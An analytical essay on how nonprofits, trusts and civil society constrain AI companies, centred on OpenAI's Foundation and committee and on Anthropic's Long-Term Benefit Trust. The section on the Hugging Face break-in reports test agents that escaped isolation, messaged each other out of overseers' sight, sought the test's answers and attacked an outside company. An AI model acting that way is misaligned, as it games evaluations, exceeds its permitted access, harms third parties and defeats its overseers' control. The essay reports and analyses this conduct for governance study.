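# Nonprofit and Civil-Society Oversight of AI Companies: Which Mechanisms Constrain Them

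## What counts as a constraint on a company

A handful of private companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The best known in the United States are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google, which makes Gemini; Meta; and xAI, which belongs to SpaceX. All five signed voluntary safety commitments at the White House in September 2026, along with the chipmaker Nvidia (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, 2026). Their products have spread quickly. OpenAI announced in July 2026 that it had passed one billion active users and two million business customers (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*, 2026). Three months later, the head of Google's parent company gave the same figure of one billion for the Gemini app (Xinhua, *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income*, 2026).

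Governments can restrict AI companies by law. Many other people try to restrict them by other means, and much of that effort comes from civil society, meaning organised groups outside government and business, such as charities, campaign groups, unions and universities. Investors, customers and the companies' employees fall outside that definition, but they often act on what campaigners and researchers find, and they have some of the stronger means of influencing the companies.

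An effort by a nonprofit or civil-society group constrains a company if it makes the company act differently and give up something it values. Publishing a safety report does not meet this test if the company was glad to publish it.

### Boards, duties and corporate forms

A company's board of directors hires and fires its top executives and sets its long-term plans. Directors owe fiduciary duties, which are legal obligations to act in someone else's interest instead of their own. Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, and the state's guide to its law, *The Delaware Way*, describes two such duties. The duty of loyalty requires directors to serve the corporation and its stockholders, and forbids them to break the law for profit. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves before they decide. Under the "business judgment rule", judges do not second-guess a decision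 that a board without conflicts of interest made carefully and in good faith, even if it turned out badly. They find a breach of the duty of care only in cases of gross negligence. A board that studies the evidence therefore runs little legal risk in approving a risky but lawful product, and about as little in holding it back if its members believe that caution serves the corporation.

A nonprofit has no shareholders and cannot pay out its surplus to owners, and its board serves a stated purpose. A nonprofit can still control a business, as OpenAI's nonprofit does.

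A public benefit corporation falls between an ordinary company and a nonprofit. OpenAI's for-profit company and Anthropic both have this form. It is run for profit, but the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires its directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in its charter. The enforcement provisions are weak. Directors owe no duty under these provisions to the people who are supposed to benefit, so a member of the public harmed by a product cannot sue over the balance the board struck. Only stockholders can, and only if they hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. In a private company worth $500 billion, suing would therefore require a $10 billion stake, while after a stock-market listing a $2 million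 holding would be enough. Stockholders who sue must then show that the directors were uninformed or conflicted, or that no sensible person would have approved the decision. The company must also report on its public benefit to its stockholders every two years, but it does not have to publish the report.

The public benefit corporation form is good at protecting directors who want to put the mission first. In an ordinary company, directors who sell control generally have to seek the best price for stockholders, a standard called *Revlon* after the case that set it. Cooley's *Court holds Revlon duties don’t apply to PBC in change-of-control transaction* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a Delaware judge held for the first time that this standard does not apply to the directors of a public benefit corporation, because the statute requires them to weigh other things as well. Such a board may turn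 down the highest bidder for the sake of its mission, but the ruling does not require it to.

A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangers it tests its models for and what it will do if it finds them. The company writes the framework itself and can usually change it.

### Advice, oversight, accountability and constraint

Suppose an outside group believes that a company is about to release a dangerous model. If the company has invited the group's opinion but is free to ignore it, the group can only advise. AI companies have tried this with panels of eminent outsiders. *The AI Accountability Ecosystem in the Era of Large Language Models* (Percy and d'Avila Garcez, 2026) argues that these panels could not drive change from inside, so their members voiced their concerns publicly, which further alienated people inside the companies. This is a judgement, not a measurement,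 but it is plausible because advisers whom the company ignores can only stay quiet or go public.

Oversight means watching and judging a company's conduct, with or without the power to change it. A research group that grades companies on their safety practices exercises oversight even if no company reads the grades.

Mark Bovens's 2007 paper *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* defines accountability narrowly. An actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor "may face consequences". Bovens, a political scientist, wrote the definition for European public institutions, but it also applies well to companies. The forum can be a court, a parliament, an auditor or a journalist. The obligation to explain can be informal or even self-imposed, as when an organisation volunteers for an audit. The consequences range from fines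 to the discomfort of answering questions in front of television cameras, and someone other than the forum may impose them. For example, an ombudsman often cannot punish anyone, but a parliament that reads the ombudsman's findings can.

Scholars have disagreed over whether the definition of accountability should include consequences, since some regard reporting, debate and judgement as enough. Bovens includes them, arguing that the possibility of a sanction, even if never imposed, separates being held to account from merely providing information. Later work has largely kept this scheme. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* sets out the same sequence of explanation, debate and consequences. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, applies it to AI systems themselves and finds that too many are unaccountable because people cannot question them, let alone sanction them.

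The definition excludes transparency and consultation, though both are often called accountability. A company can publish hundreds of pages about its models without any particular body having the job of reading them, asking about the gaps and responding to the answers. Consultation gathers views before a decision but doesn't require anyone to answer for it afterwards. Bovens also doubts whether relations between public agencies and interest groups or charities amount to full accountability, since these groups often cannot impose sanctions. His doubt applies at least as strongly to AI companies, which are private and don't owe such groups an explanation.

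A constraint is something that makes a company act differently from how it would otherwise have acted, to its own disadvantage in some way. Constraint overlaps with accountability, but either can occur without the other. A company that explains itself to a forum, accepts public criticism and a small fine, and then carries on as before has been held accountable but not constrained. A large customer that leaves without comment may force a company to change its policy, even though nobody asked for or gave an explanation.

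The White House commitments show that a company's promise can become more specific without becoming a constraint. The signatories accepted a four-point plan built around independent audits and internal controls, which *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) places within a self-regulatory approach. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that by December the six companies had agreed to engage outside auditors by the end of the month and set January dates for control standards and board reviews. These dates make a broken promise easier to notice, but whether the auditors constrain the companies will depend on what happens when an auditor objects to something a company badly wants to do.

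### Vetoes and penalties

A constraint can work in two ways. The first is a veto, which removes an option. For example, a body with the legal power to block a model's release can stop the company from releasing it. In principle, the veto holds however much profit is at stake. This makes vetoes attractive, and it is why so much argument about AI companies concerns control rights, the legal powers to elect directors or block decisions. But a veto works only if its holder hears of the decision in time and is willing to take the blame for stopping it, and if the company cannot reorganise itself to remove the veto.

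A penalty leaves the option open and makes it expensive. Economists reason about crime in much the same way: the would-be offender compares the gain with the punishment, discounted by the chance of escaping it. For a company that is weighing some piece of conduct, let G be the gain compared with the next best course, such as waiting three months. Let p be the chance that the conduct becomes known to people who could punish it. Let q be the chance that those people, once they know, actually impose the loss, and let L be the size of that loss in fines, departing staff, cancelled contracts or a lower share price. The expected loss is the product of the last three, and the penalty deters when

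p × q × L > G.

Suppose a company can gain $300 million by releasing a model before finishing its safety tests, but will lose $1 billion if the skipped tests come to light and customers and staff react. If the chance of exposure is 0.5 and the chance of a reaction after exposure is 0.2, the expected loss is 0.5 × 0.2 × $1 billion, or $100 million, and the company goes ahead. Now suppose that better access for outsiders raises the chance of exposure to 0.9, and better organisation among customers raises the chance of a reaction to 0.4. The expected loss rises to $360 million and the company holds back, although the penalty is still $1 billion.

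If exposure becomes certain in the first invented case (p = 1) and q stays at 0.2, the expected loss is $200 million and the company still releases early. This illustrates Bovens's point about transparency, that perfect information changes nothing if the people who receive it seldom act. Because the terms are multiplied, a value near zero for any one of them keeps the expected loss small, so even the threat of a ruinous penalty has almost no deterrent effect if nobody would carry it out.

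The inequality assumes that the company knows p and q, but its decisions depend on what executives believe about them, and executives may be too optimistic. It also treats the company as a single person. Bovens describes the "problem of many hands": so many people take part in a decision that outsiders cannot tell who made it, and an organisation's conduct results from "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". Punishing the whole organisation avoids the need to find the person responsible, but the loss may then fall on shareholders, and L may be close to zero for the executive who pushed for the early release and keeps the bonus.

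### Four questions for any mechanism

Each term of the inequality can be assessed for a nonprofit owner, an auditor, a newspaper or a staff petition. The value of p depends on what the overseers can see. An assessor who can test an unreleased model may find problems that a newspaper could learn about only from a leak. Someone who sees only the finished product will usually be too late to veto it.

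The next element is leverage, the ability to block an action or to hurt the company for taking it. It includes both the veto and the size of L, and overseers differ enormously in how much they have. Percy and d'Avila Garcez count investors, creditors, insurers and employees among the market actors who can hold developers to account. They put auditors, benchmark designers and the testers who attack models to find their flaws in a separate group that makes developers' conduct visible. On this division, the people who know most about a model often can't hurt the company themselves, so oversight depends a good deal on whether their knowledge reaches the people who can.

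Leverage has no effect if its holder will not use it, so independence is the main influence on q. Trustees who owe their seats to management, or an assessor who hopes for another contract, may see a problem clearly and have strong leverage but still not use it. Capture, in which an overseer comes to serve the company it oversees, is the extreme case.

Overseers have the least control over G, the company's gain from going ahead. In the invented example, the company held back because an expected loss of $360 million exceeded a gain of $300 million. If a rival announces a competing model and the gain from releasing first rises to $400 million, the same company with the same overseers goes ahead. Each mechanism therefore has to be judged by whether it still works under financial or competitive pressure, and its record in quiet years is weak evidence of that. A veto seems more robust because it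 does not depend directly on G, though the larger the gain, the more a company will spend on persuading or replacing the veto holder.

No mechanism is likely to do well on all four counts. Percy and d'Avila Garcez conclude that no single one is sufficient. They add that independent directors, government hearings and political oversight, in principle society's strongest tools, do not seem to work on the leading AI companies. They cite the account of a former OpenAI board member, which is weak support for such a broad claim. Adding more overseers also creates what Bovens calls the "problem of many eyes". Each overseer applies its own criteria, so an organisation that answers to all of them faces conflicting demands. A company can then choose to satisfy the least demanding overseer and advertise the result.

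### What a billion users change

Wide use of a product weakens penalties because people who have built their work around it are slow to abandon it. A business that has built a model into its customer service has to weigh its disapproval of the developer against the cost of rebuilding, which lowers q. Customers can still leave, though, and companies respond when they do. BNN Bloomberg describes businesses moving to cheaper and less sophisticated models, many of them Chinese and open-source, and OpenAI cutting the price of one of its models by 80%. But those customers were leaving over price, which doesn't show that they would leave over safety.

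Wide use also affects what outsiders can know. If a product with a billion users seriously harms one in a million, it has a thousand victims. Each sees a single case, which might be a fluke, and only the company has the records needed to connect the cases. But a thousand people are far more likely than ten to include someone who complains loudly, sues or calls a reporter. They may also notice things that no tester could. Percy and d'Avila Garcez cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which found that systems often perform well in controlled tests before release and then behave unpredictably in the real world. They argue for continuous monitoring after release, with users and civil society among those who report failures. Such monitoring would raise p for harms that users encounter, but it would do little about a test the company skipped or a warning it buried, because users never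 see those.

### Why it is hard to say what caused a change

Even when a company changes course, the reason is often unclear. The six companies agreed to hire auditors after the White House had pressed for them and safety researchers had asked for outside audits for years. Some of the companies may have intended to hire auditors anyway and found it convenient to present the plan as a concession. Anyone who campaigned for audits can claim credit, but the hiring alone will not show who deserves it.

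Calling something a constraint on a company implies that the company would have acted differently without it, which nobody can observe directly. The strongest evidence is internal documents or testimony showing what the company planned before the pressure began. A comparison with a similar company that faced no such pressure also helps, as does a reversal once the pressure lifts. Timing alone is weak evidence because several pressures tend to arrive together. For example, a critical news story prompts an open letter, employees sign it, and a senator writes to the chief executive. If the company acts a week later, the timing doesn't show which of these mattered. The company's own explanation is even weaker evidence, since it has reasons to say it acted on principle rather than in response to critics.

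It is also easy to overlook a constraint that works by deterrence. Bovens observes that many actors anticipate a forum's disapproval and adjust their policies beforehand. If the prospect of a penalty leads an executive to drop an idea before anyone writes it down, an outsider can't tell the overseer from one with no influence. The most informative cases are therefore open conflicts, in which a company plainly wanted one thing and a mechanism required another, though these overrepresent occasions when deterrence had already failed.

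## A nonprofit that controls the company: OpenAI

A nonprofit can control a company without owning most of its shares, as long as it can choose the people who run it. A company can issue one class of stock that carries the power to elect directors and others that carry little more than a claim on profits. OpenAI has had such an arrangement since its restructuring in 2025. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation owns about a quarter of the for-profit company's stock, according to Ebrahim (2026), a scholar of nonprofit accountability at Tufts University, but the Foundation appoints all of the company's directors.

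The Foundation can replace the company's directors, which no outside critic can do. Its own directors owe their duties to the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of work) benefits all of humanity. Humanity as a whole cannot sue a board that neglects this mission, so Delaware law makes the state's attorney general the representative of a nonprofit's beneficiaries, as the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains.

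The Foundation also has a large financial stake in the company it supervises. Its shares and share rights were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). If a delay lowers OpenAI's value, the Foundation has less money to give away.

### The dismissal of November 2023

In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The board had the legal power to dismiss him, and no court reversed the decision. Altman returned five days later, after employees protested, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Investors had also pressed for his return.

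Several of the people involved later testified in *Musk v. Altman*, the 2026 trial in which Elon Musk, a co-founder, accused OpenAI's leaders of "stealing the charity". The jury sided with OpenAI, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director, said he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year before the board acted. Helen Toner, an AI safety researcher on the board, said the decision was based on a "pattern of behavior" involving honesty and candour rather than a single act. Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial for the technology site The Verge, reports that Toner learned about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter. Toner was not surprised, because she was used to the board being poorly informed, and she concluded that Altman was "not motivated to help the board perform the oversight role".

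The board's power failed because it covered only Altman's job. OpenAI's value came from researchers, who could resign, and from computing power that investors paid for, and the board could not order either group to stay. If most of the staff had followed Altman to another firm, the directors would have controlled a company with hardly anyone in it, while the same people built the same models with no nonprofit above them. That outcome would arguably have been worse for the mission than taking Altman back, so the prospect of it deterred the board, just as a large enough expected loss deters companies.

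The board's ignorance further weakened its position. Directors who learn of their company's main product from social media will struggle to document a case against its chief executive, and a pattern of behaviour is harder to explain to frightened employees than one flagrant act. Two of the directors who tried to remove him also left the board. Toner resigned after a move that "backfired", in the words of WIRED's *I Actually Thought He Was Going to Hit Me*, and Natasha McCauley resigned after the reinstatement, according to the Piedmont Exedra. Adam D'Angelo kept his seat. This outcome may deter current directors from attempting another dismissal.

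A nonprofit owner may still be able to overrule its company in some cases. Dismissing a popular chief executive forces every employee to take a side, but asking for a model's release to be delayed by a month probably does not. OpenAI's later arrangements rely much more on the power to delay releases, which they give to the Safety and Security Committee.

When OpenAI (2024) announced the committee in May 2024, it could only make recommendations to the full board, and Altman was one of the four directors who led it. OpenAI later appointed Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, to the board and the committee. In September 2024 the board gave the committee authority to oversee how OpenAI develops and releases its models. Altman has since left the committee, and Kolter now chairs it.

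### What the agreements of 2025 require

OpenAI first proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. According to the Delaware Department of Justice, it changed the plan after pressure from the attorneys general of Delaware and California, and in October 2025 both officials agreed not to object to a version that kept the nonprofit in control. This is good evidence of constraint, because OpenAI accepted a different structure from the one it wanted. However, the decisive pressure came from public officials with legal powers over charities. Civil-society groups had also campaigned against the original plan, but nobody has shown how much they contributed to the change.

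The terms appear in a Statement of No Objection from Delaware and a memorandum of understanding that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI. The two documents have largely the same content. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), California Attorney General Rob Bonta described "extensive negotiations" and concessions secured. The clause numbers below are those of the California memorandum.

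**Control of the company's board (clauses 2 and 7).** The Foundation holds a special class of shares, Class N. As long as it keeps them, its board has the sole power to appoint the company's directors. Its board can also remove directors, but Not For Private Gain, a coalition that includes the advocacy groups Encode AI and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, pointed out in November 2025 that this power is not exclusive. Somebody else can therefore dismiss a director whom the Foundation wants to keep, although only the Foundation can appoint a replacement.

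Clause 7 is meant to stop the company from escaping this control by reorganising itself. The company needs the Foundation's written approval before it changes its stated mission, sells itself or a material part of its assets, issues more Class N shares, or changes its charter in a way that particularly disadvantages the Foundation. It needs the same approval to create new shares that vote on directors, except for some issues of what the memorandum calls Class B stock. The Foundation's board can still choose to give up its Class N shares.

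**The duty to consider only the mission (clause 8).** Directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation balance stockholders' interests against other considerations. On safety and security issues, OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission and "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders". If the company is weighing the gain from an early release against the expected penalty, its directors may not count the gain. This restriction is remarkable for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, but it is very hard to enforce, because a director who wants to beat a rival to market can always argue that being first serves humanity. It is also unclear which decisions count as safety issues, since some, such as when to launch a product, are business decisions too.

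The wording of the mission matters more than usual under such a rule, because the mission is the only thing the directors may consider. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's tax filing released in November 2025 describes the mission without the word "safely", which had been in every earlier filing. The omission probably has little legal effect, because Clause 3 refers to the mission in the Foundation's certificate of incorporation, which a tax form cannot amend, and because a technology that harms people on a large scale would not meet the mission's aim of benefiting all of humanity. Still, the shorter wording slightly strengthens the case of a director who favours speed.

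**The committee's powers (clauses 9 to 11).** The Safety and Security Committee is part of the Foundation's board, not the company's. A contract between the two organisations must give it "an effective approval right" over what the company does about safety and security. The committee can require the company to reduce a risk, up to halting a model's release, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Without this provision, it could only enforce limits the company had chosen.

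The committee's chair cannot sit on the company's board but can attend all its meetings. He receives whatever information the company's directors regularly receive, plus anything else they are given about AI safety. This clause does not entitle him to information about a problem if management has not told the directors about it.

**Separate directors and resources (clauses 13 and 14).** Within a year of the restructuring, at least one director besides the committee's chair had to serve only on the Foundation's board. The company must also give the Foundation, free of charge, the staff, technology and services it reasonably needs for its mission. If the two cannot agree on what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides.

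**Notice to the attorneys general (clauses 11 and 18 to 20).** The Foundation must give California 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a reduction of its Class N rights, or a move of either headquarters out of the state. It must also give advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority. The attorney general cannot veto a change under these notice provisions, but has three weeks to hire experts at the Foundation's expense and, if necessary, go to court. Senior company staff must also be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter. Ending the memorandum requires the written consent of both sides.

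### Two formal requests for delay

Kolter's testimony in *Musk v. Altman* in May 2026 is the best evidence so far that anyone has used these powers. He said the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". On many other occasions, he said, it had asked for information before its final review, and answering had also delayed the model. Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes the passage from the trial transcript and adds that, according to Kolter, nobody at the company pushed back.

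A company that postpones a launch loses revenue and part of its lead over rivals. If OpenAI would otherwise have released these models on the planned dates, the two requests were constraints in the full sense. Kolter was under oath, so he is unlikely to have invented the delays, but he was describing the usefulness of a committee he chairs. He did not publicly identify the models, explain the delays or say how long they lasted. The committee has had authority over releases since September 2024, so some of the delays may predate the restructuring, in which case the agreements with the attorneys general did not cause them.

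The absence of pushback may mean that managers accept the committee's authority. It may equally mean that the committee asked for delays that caused little disruption, or asked when the engineers already wanted more time. A request that management resisted and then obeyed would have been stronger evidence of that authority, but Kolter described none.

The informal delays may be the more dependable mechanism. A committee member who asks for another set of test results does not have to declare the model unsafe or take the blame for stopping it. The release waits because the review cannot finish. A request for data also avoids what the directors faced in 2023, when they had to announce a drastic decision and defend it to the whole staff within days. But these requests can delay only models that come up for review.

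OpenAI held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in September 2026 because it "didn't quite meet the bar" on safety, according to the company's statement in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). OpenAI described this as its own choice, but the committee may have required it or may only have agreed with a decision management had already made. OpenAI had also been under intense scrutiny for two months over its models' conduct, so the case is weak evidence of the committee's influence.

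### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing how well unreleased models could carry out cyberattacks. It had meant to keep them cut off from the internet, but they got out and looked for the answers to the test. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by the think tank IAPS, calls the break-in the first known case of an AI system choosing a target and carrying out an attack from start to finish against its developer's intentions.

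The sequence of events matters more for judging the governance than the methods do. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents (copies of a model working on separate tasks) started leaving each other messages inside OpenAI's systems and reaching the internet in May. An internal team noticed some of this late that month. On June 27, staff linked suspicious activity to the cybersecurity test but advised that stopping it "was not required", according to Not For Private Gain, which cites OpenAI's own account. In early July, the agents overloaded an internal service. The security team repaired it, and the tests resumed because the leaders handling the problem did not know what the other team had seen in May. The agents entered Hugging Face's systems a few days later.

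Hugging Face discovered the intrusion on its own and announced it on July 16. OpenAI connected the attack to its own models on July 20 and said so publicly the next day. Congressman Greg Casar wrote in a letter to Altman that roughly 1,200 agents had taken part in the message exchange and about 700 in the attack (Casar, 2026). The agents took credentials and some private data from Hugging Face. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data.

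OpenAI has never said whether the committee knew about any of the warnings before July 19, but it probably knew little. If the people leading the response to the July outage had not heard about the agents' messages, part-time directors are unlikely to have heard about them either. Toner complained that management kept the board uninformed in 2023. In 2026 part of management was uninformed too, so the chair's right to see what the company's board sees would not have helped, and neither would any other right to receive documents.

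Internal tests were also harder for the committee to stop than releases. Its best-documented power applies when a model comes up for release, and OpenAI never intended to release the research model that did most of the damage. The memorandum covers model "development" as well as deployment, so the committee could arguably have required safer tests. But it seems to lack an occasion to do so, because an internal test of a research model, unlike a release, has no set date or final review unless the company creates one. OpenAI has not published the contract that defines the committee's approval right.

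After the disclosure, the committee took part in the response. OpenAI (2026) said in July that it was reviewing the incident "with oversight from the Safety and Security Committee" and regularly briefing the committee on new controls. These controls slowed its research. By late August, OpenAI had also paused part of the training of its newest models and kept its largest planned run on hold, at what it called "significant cost". It is unclear whether the committee required these measures. OpenAI's August 26 account describes the pause at length without mentioning the committee, and the contents list of the accompanying technical report has no section on the committee or the board.

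There are other explanations. Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement, Congress was asking questions, and OpenAI's managers had good reason of their own to fear another attack. In *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) list inquiries by a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general, including California's. They also argue that talk of "rogue" agents distracts investigators from managers' decisions. They have a point here, since the agents' conduct is by now fairly well documented but that of their supervisors is not.

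The pause did not last long. Not For Private Gain report that OpenAI restarted its largest training run on August 28, two days after publishing its account. On September 1 it announced that Astra, its next major model, was the first to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety framework, as set out in OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. It released Astra within days. Сизов (2026) reports in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, a Ukrainian account of reporting by TechCrunch, that the committee has the final word on such releases and that Kolter had not commented publicly on the incidents. The committee therefore presumably allowed the release, some six weeks after the company admitted losing control of another model. That may have been the right decision, given the added safeguards, but outsiders cannot tell because the committee has published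 no reasons.

Much remains unpublished. Casar complained that OpenAI had not released the logs, said how often its models had reached the internet without permission, or explained how it classified the models under its safety framework before the test began. The outside investigators whom OpenAI invited had six days of supervised access and could examine only the period from June 26 to July 13. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, objects that the technical report includes essentially nothing about what OpenAI's employees were thinking. For the Foundation, the most important omission is a chronology of what the committee learned and when. Boards usually keep their deliberations private, and some details of the attack could help other attackers, but a list of the dates on which the committee was briefed would neither reveal its deliberations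 nor help attackers.

### Overlapping boards and part-time overseers

Not For Private Gain published its assessment in September 2026, before the Foundation's board changed. It found that six of the Foundation's ten directors had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. All ten except Kolter also sat on the company's board. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs a company that builds chatbots with OpenAI's models. D'Angelo runs Quora, whose chatbot platform is a large OpenAI customer. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined in July, lead Nubank and BNY, financial companies that are also OpenAI customers. The memorandum requires a majority of independent directors on the company's board, but it lets that board decide whether a director's outside interests compromise their judgement.

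On September 9 the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, a prominent researcher on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims people intend), to its own board and to the committee. He attends the company's board meetings only as a non-voting observer. Two of the Foundation's eleven directors now sit outside the company's board, and OpenAI has met the requirement in clause 14 about six weeks before the deadline. In the *OpenAI Report Card*, issued a year after the restructuring, critics wrote that OpenAI "met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control, but not the intent".

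The overlap matters most for the power to remove directors. Nine of the eleven people who hold that power would be voting on themselves or on fellow directors of the company. Such a board seems unlikely to dismiss the company's directors for putting profit ahead of safety. But a fully separate board may learn little about the company, as the 2023 board's experience shows. Directors who serve on both boards know more about the company but have less reason to act against it. To address this, the memorandum keeps the committee's chair off the company's board but lets him attend its meetings. Christiano's position as an observer follows the same idea.

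The critics' complaint about staff is harder to answer. Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the Foundation employs anyone to help it oversee the company. The Foundation made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, mostly for its grant programmes, and still had no chief executive in September. Taylor testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization", even though its committee can halt a release.

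OpenAI can reply that the expertise exists elsewhere in the organization. Lopatto and Field (2026) reported that Kolter told the court about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI, and the Foundation is entitled to ask for the company's staff. But these people work for the company and produce much of the evidence the committee has to judge. A few part-time directors can question a safety report, but they will find it difficult to check one without analysts of their own.

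Christiano's appointment is the best evidence in OpenAI's favor. The OpenAI Foundation praised him as an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate, and he has acted as one. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. In November he put the risk of an AI takeover the following year at about 10% and said of AI companies' work on algorithms that "they should stop that right now" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

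*OpenAI Report Card* seems too harsh in treating the timing of the appointment as public relations after the Hugging Face affair. The extra seat is a result of the agreement, and Clause 14 required the Foundation to find someone by late October, but nothing required it to choose a person who would say such things in public. It is less clear what Christiano can achieve from the seat, because he is one member of a committee and the research he wants stopped happens long before any model comes up for release. He has asked the world to judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results", but the committee has so far supplied very little that anyone could verify.

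### The annual report and a stock-market listing

Clause 17 should have supplied some of this information. In it, OpenAI promised to publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year, which goes beyond Delaware's reporting rule. The restructuring took effect in late October 2025, and no such report appears to have come out by early December 2026. OpenAI might argue that the report is not yet late because the clause sets no exact date, though the phrase "at least annually" is clear. Even a report published on time could say little, because the company's board largely decides what goes into it, as Ebrahim observes. Not For Private Gain had asked for an account of when the committee used its powers, what staff it has, and what it heard about the incidents before July.

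On paper, the Foundation's Class N rights would survive if OpenAI sold shares to the public, which it reportedly plans to do in 2027 or sooner. The rights last as long as the Foundation keeps its Class N shares, and investors who buy stock on an exchange would not gain the power to appoint directors. If the bankers arranging the sale wanted to weaken these rights, they would need the Foundation's consent, and California would get 21 days' notice. The committee's approval right is less certain to survive because it rests on a contract that the public has not seen.

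A listing could even help in some respects. OpenAI would have to describe its share classes to investors in detail, and the contract might become public along with other important agreements. Clause 8 would also become more useful as a defense for the directors. Far more stockholders would hold enough shares to sue over how the directors balanced profit against other interests, but in suits about safety or security, the directors could answer that the charter forbids them to consider profit.

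The greater danger is that a listing would put pressure on the people who hold the rights. Every delay would affect the share price within minutes, in full view of employees who own stock and of the Foundation, which has most of its wealth in the same shares. In 2023 OpenAI's staff and investors reversed a decision by the nonprofit's board in five days, even though the company was private. A listed company would have far more investors, and nine of the Foundation's eleven directors would also face their anger as directors of the company.

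## Trusts and boards created by the company: Anthropic and Meta

Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026, before OpenAI. It expected to net about $117 billion from the offering and a concurrent private share sale, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). Its founders set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust instead of giving a nonprofit ownership of the company. The trust is a small body of trustees who have no financial stake in Anthropic and elect most of its directors. Meta created a much weaker body, the Oversight Board, which rules on individual posts on Facebook and Instagram.

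OpenAI's nonprofit is older than the company it controls, and state officials can hold it to charity law. By contrast, Anthropic created its trust and Meta created the Oversight Board, and each company's lawyers drafted the documents that give the new body its powers. Anyone who can rewrite those documents can weaken the overseer, so the rules for amending them matter as much as the powers.

### How the trust elects directors

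Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that when the company closed its Series C funding round in 2023, it amended its charter to create Class T stock, which only the trust may hold. The stock mainly lets the trust elect and remove directors, and gives it no claim on profits.

The trust has five seats. Anthropic's executives picked the first five trustees, who were then to elect their successors for one-year terms. There may be further rules that are not public. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, points out that Anthropic had not published the trust agreement.

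In the spring of 2024, the trust could elect one of Anthropic's five directors, and this was scheduled to rise to two in July and three in November, according to a comment on *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (Stein-Perlman, 2024). The trust was slow to use this right. Anthropic did not announce that trust-appointed directors made up a majority until April 14, 2026, about 17 months after the November date. The appointment of Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, created the majority.

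Outsiders could not easily check Anthropic's count. The business ethicist Ewan Kingston first assumed it included Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors, whose announcement had not mentioned the trust. Kingston later thought it more likely that Anthropic was counting its president, Daniela Amodei. But loops assigns Amodei's seat to the common stockholders and concludes by elimination that the trust appointed Liddell, which is probably the better reading.

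The trust's majority lasted just over five weeks. Jay Kreps, another of the trust's directors, resigned on May 22, leaving three directors elected by the trust and three by stockholders. Under the rules then in force, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie. Kreps's seat was still empty in late October, when Anthropic filed to go public. The trust could have restored its majority at any time by filling the seat. It didn't do so for five months, which suggests that the trustees saw no urgent need to outvote the other directors.

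### What changed at the listing

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed with the US securities regulator on October 26, sets out five classes of stock.

| Class | Holder | Voting power | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One vote per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote, which also fills the board seats the trust does not | No |
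| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes most of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few specified matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it | Yes |

The founders' Class F share was new. Any four of the seven founders decide how it votes (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). If they cannot form a majority, its votes split in the same proportions as Class A's. The share lapses once the founders' company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*), whereas Class T has no expiry date.

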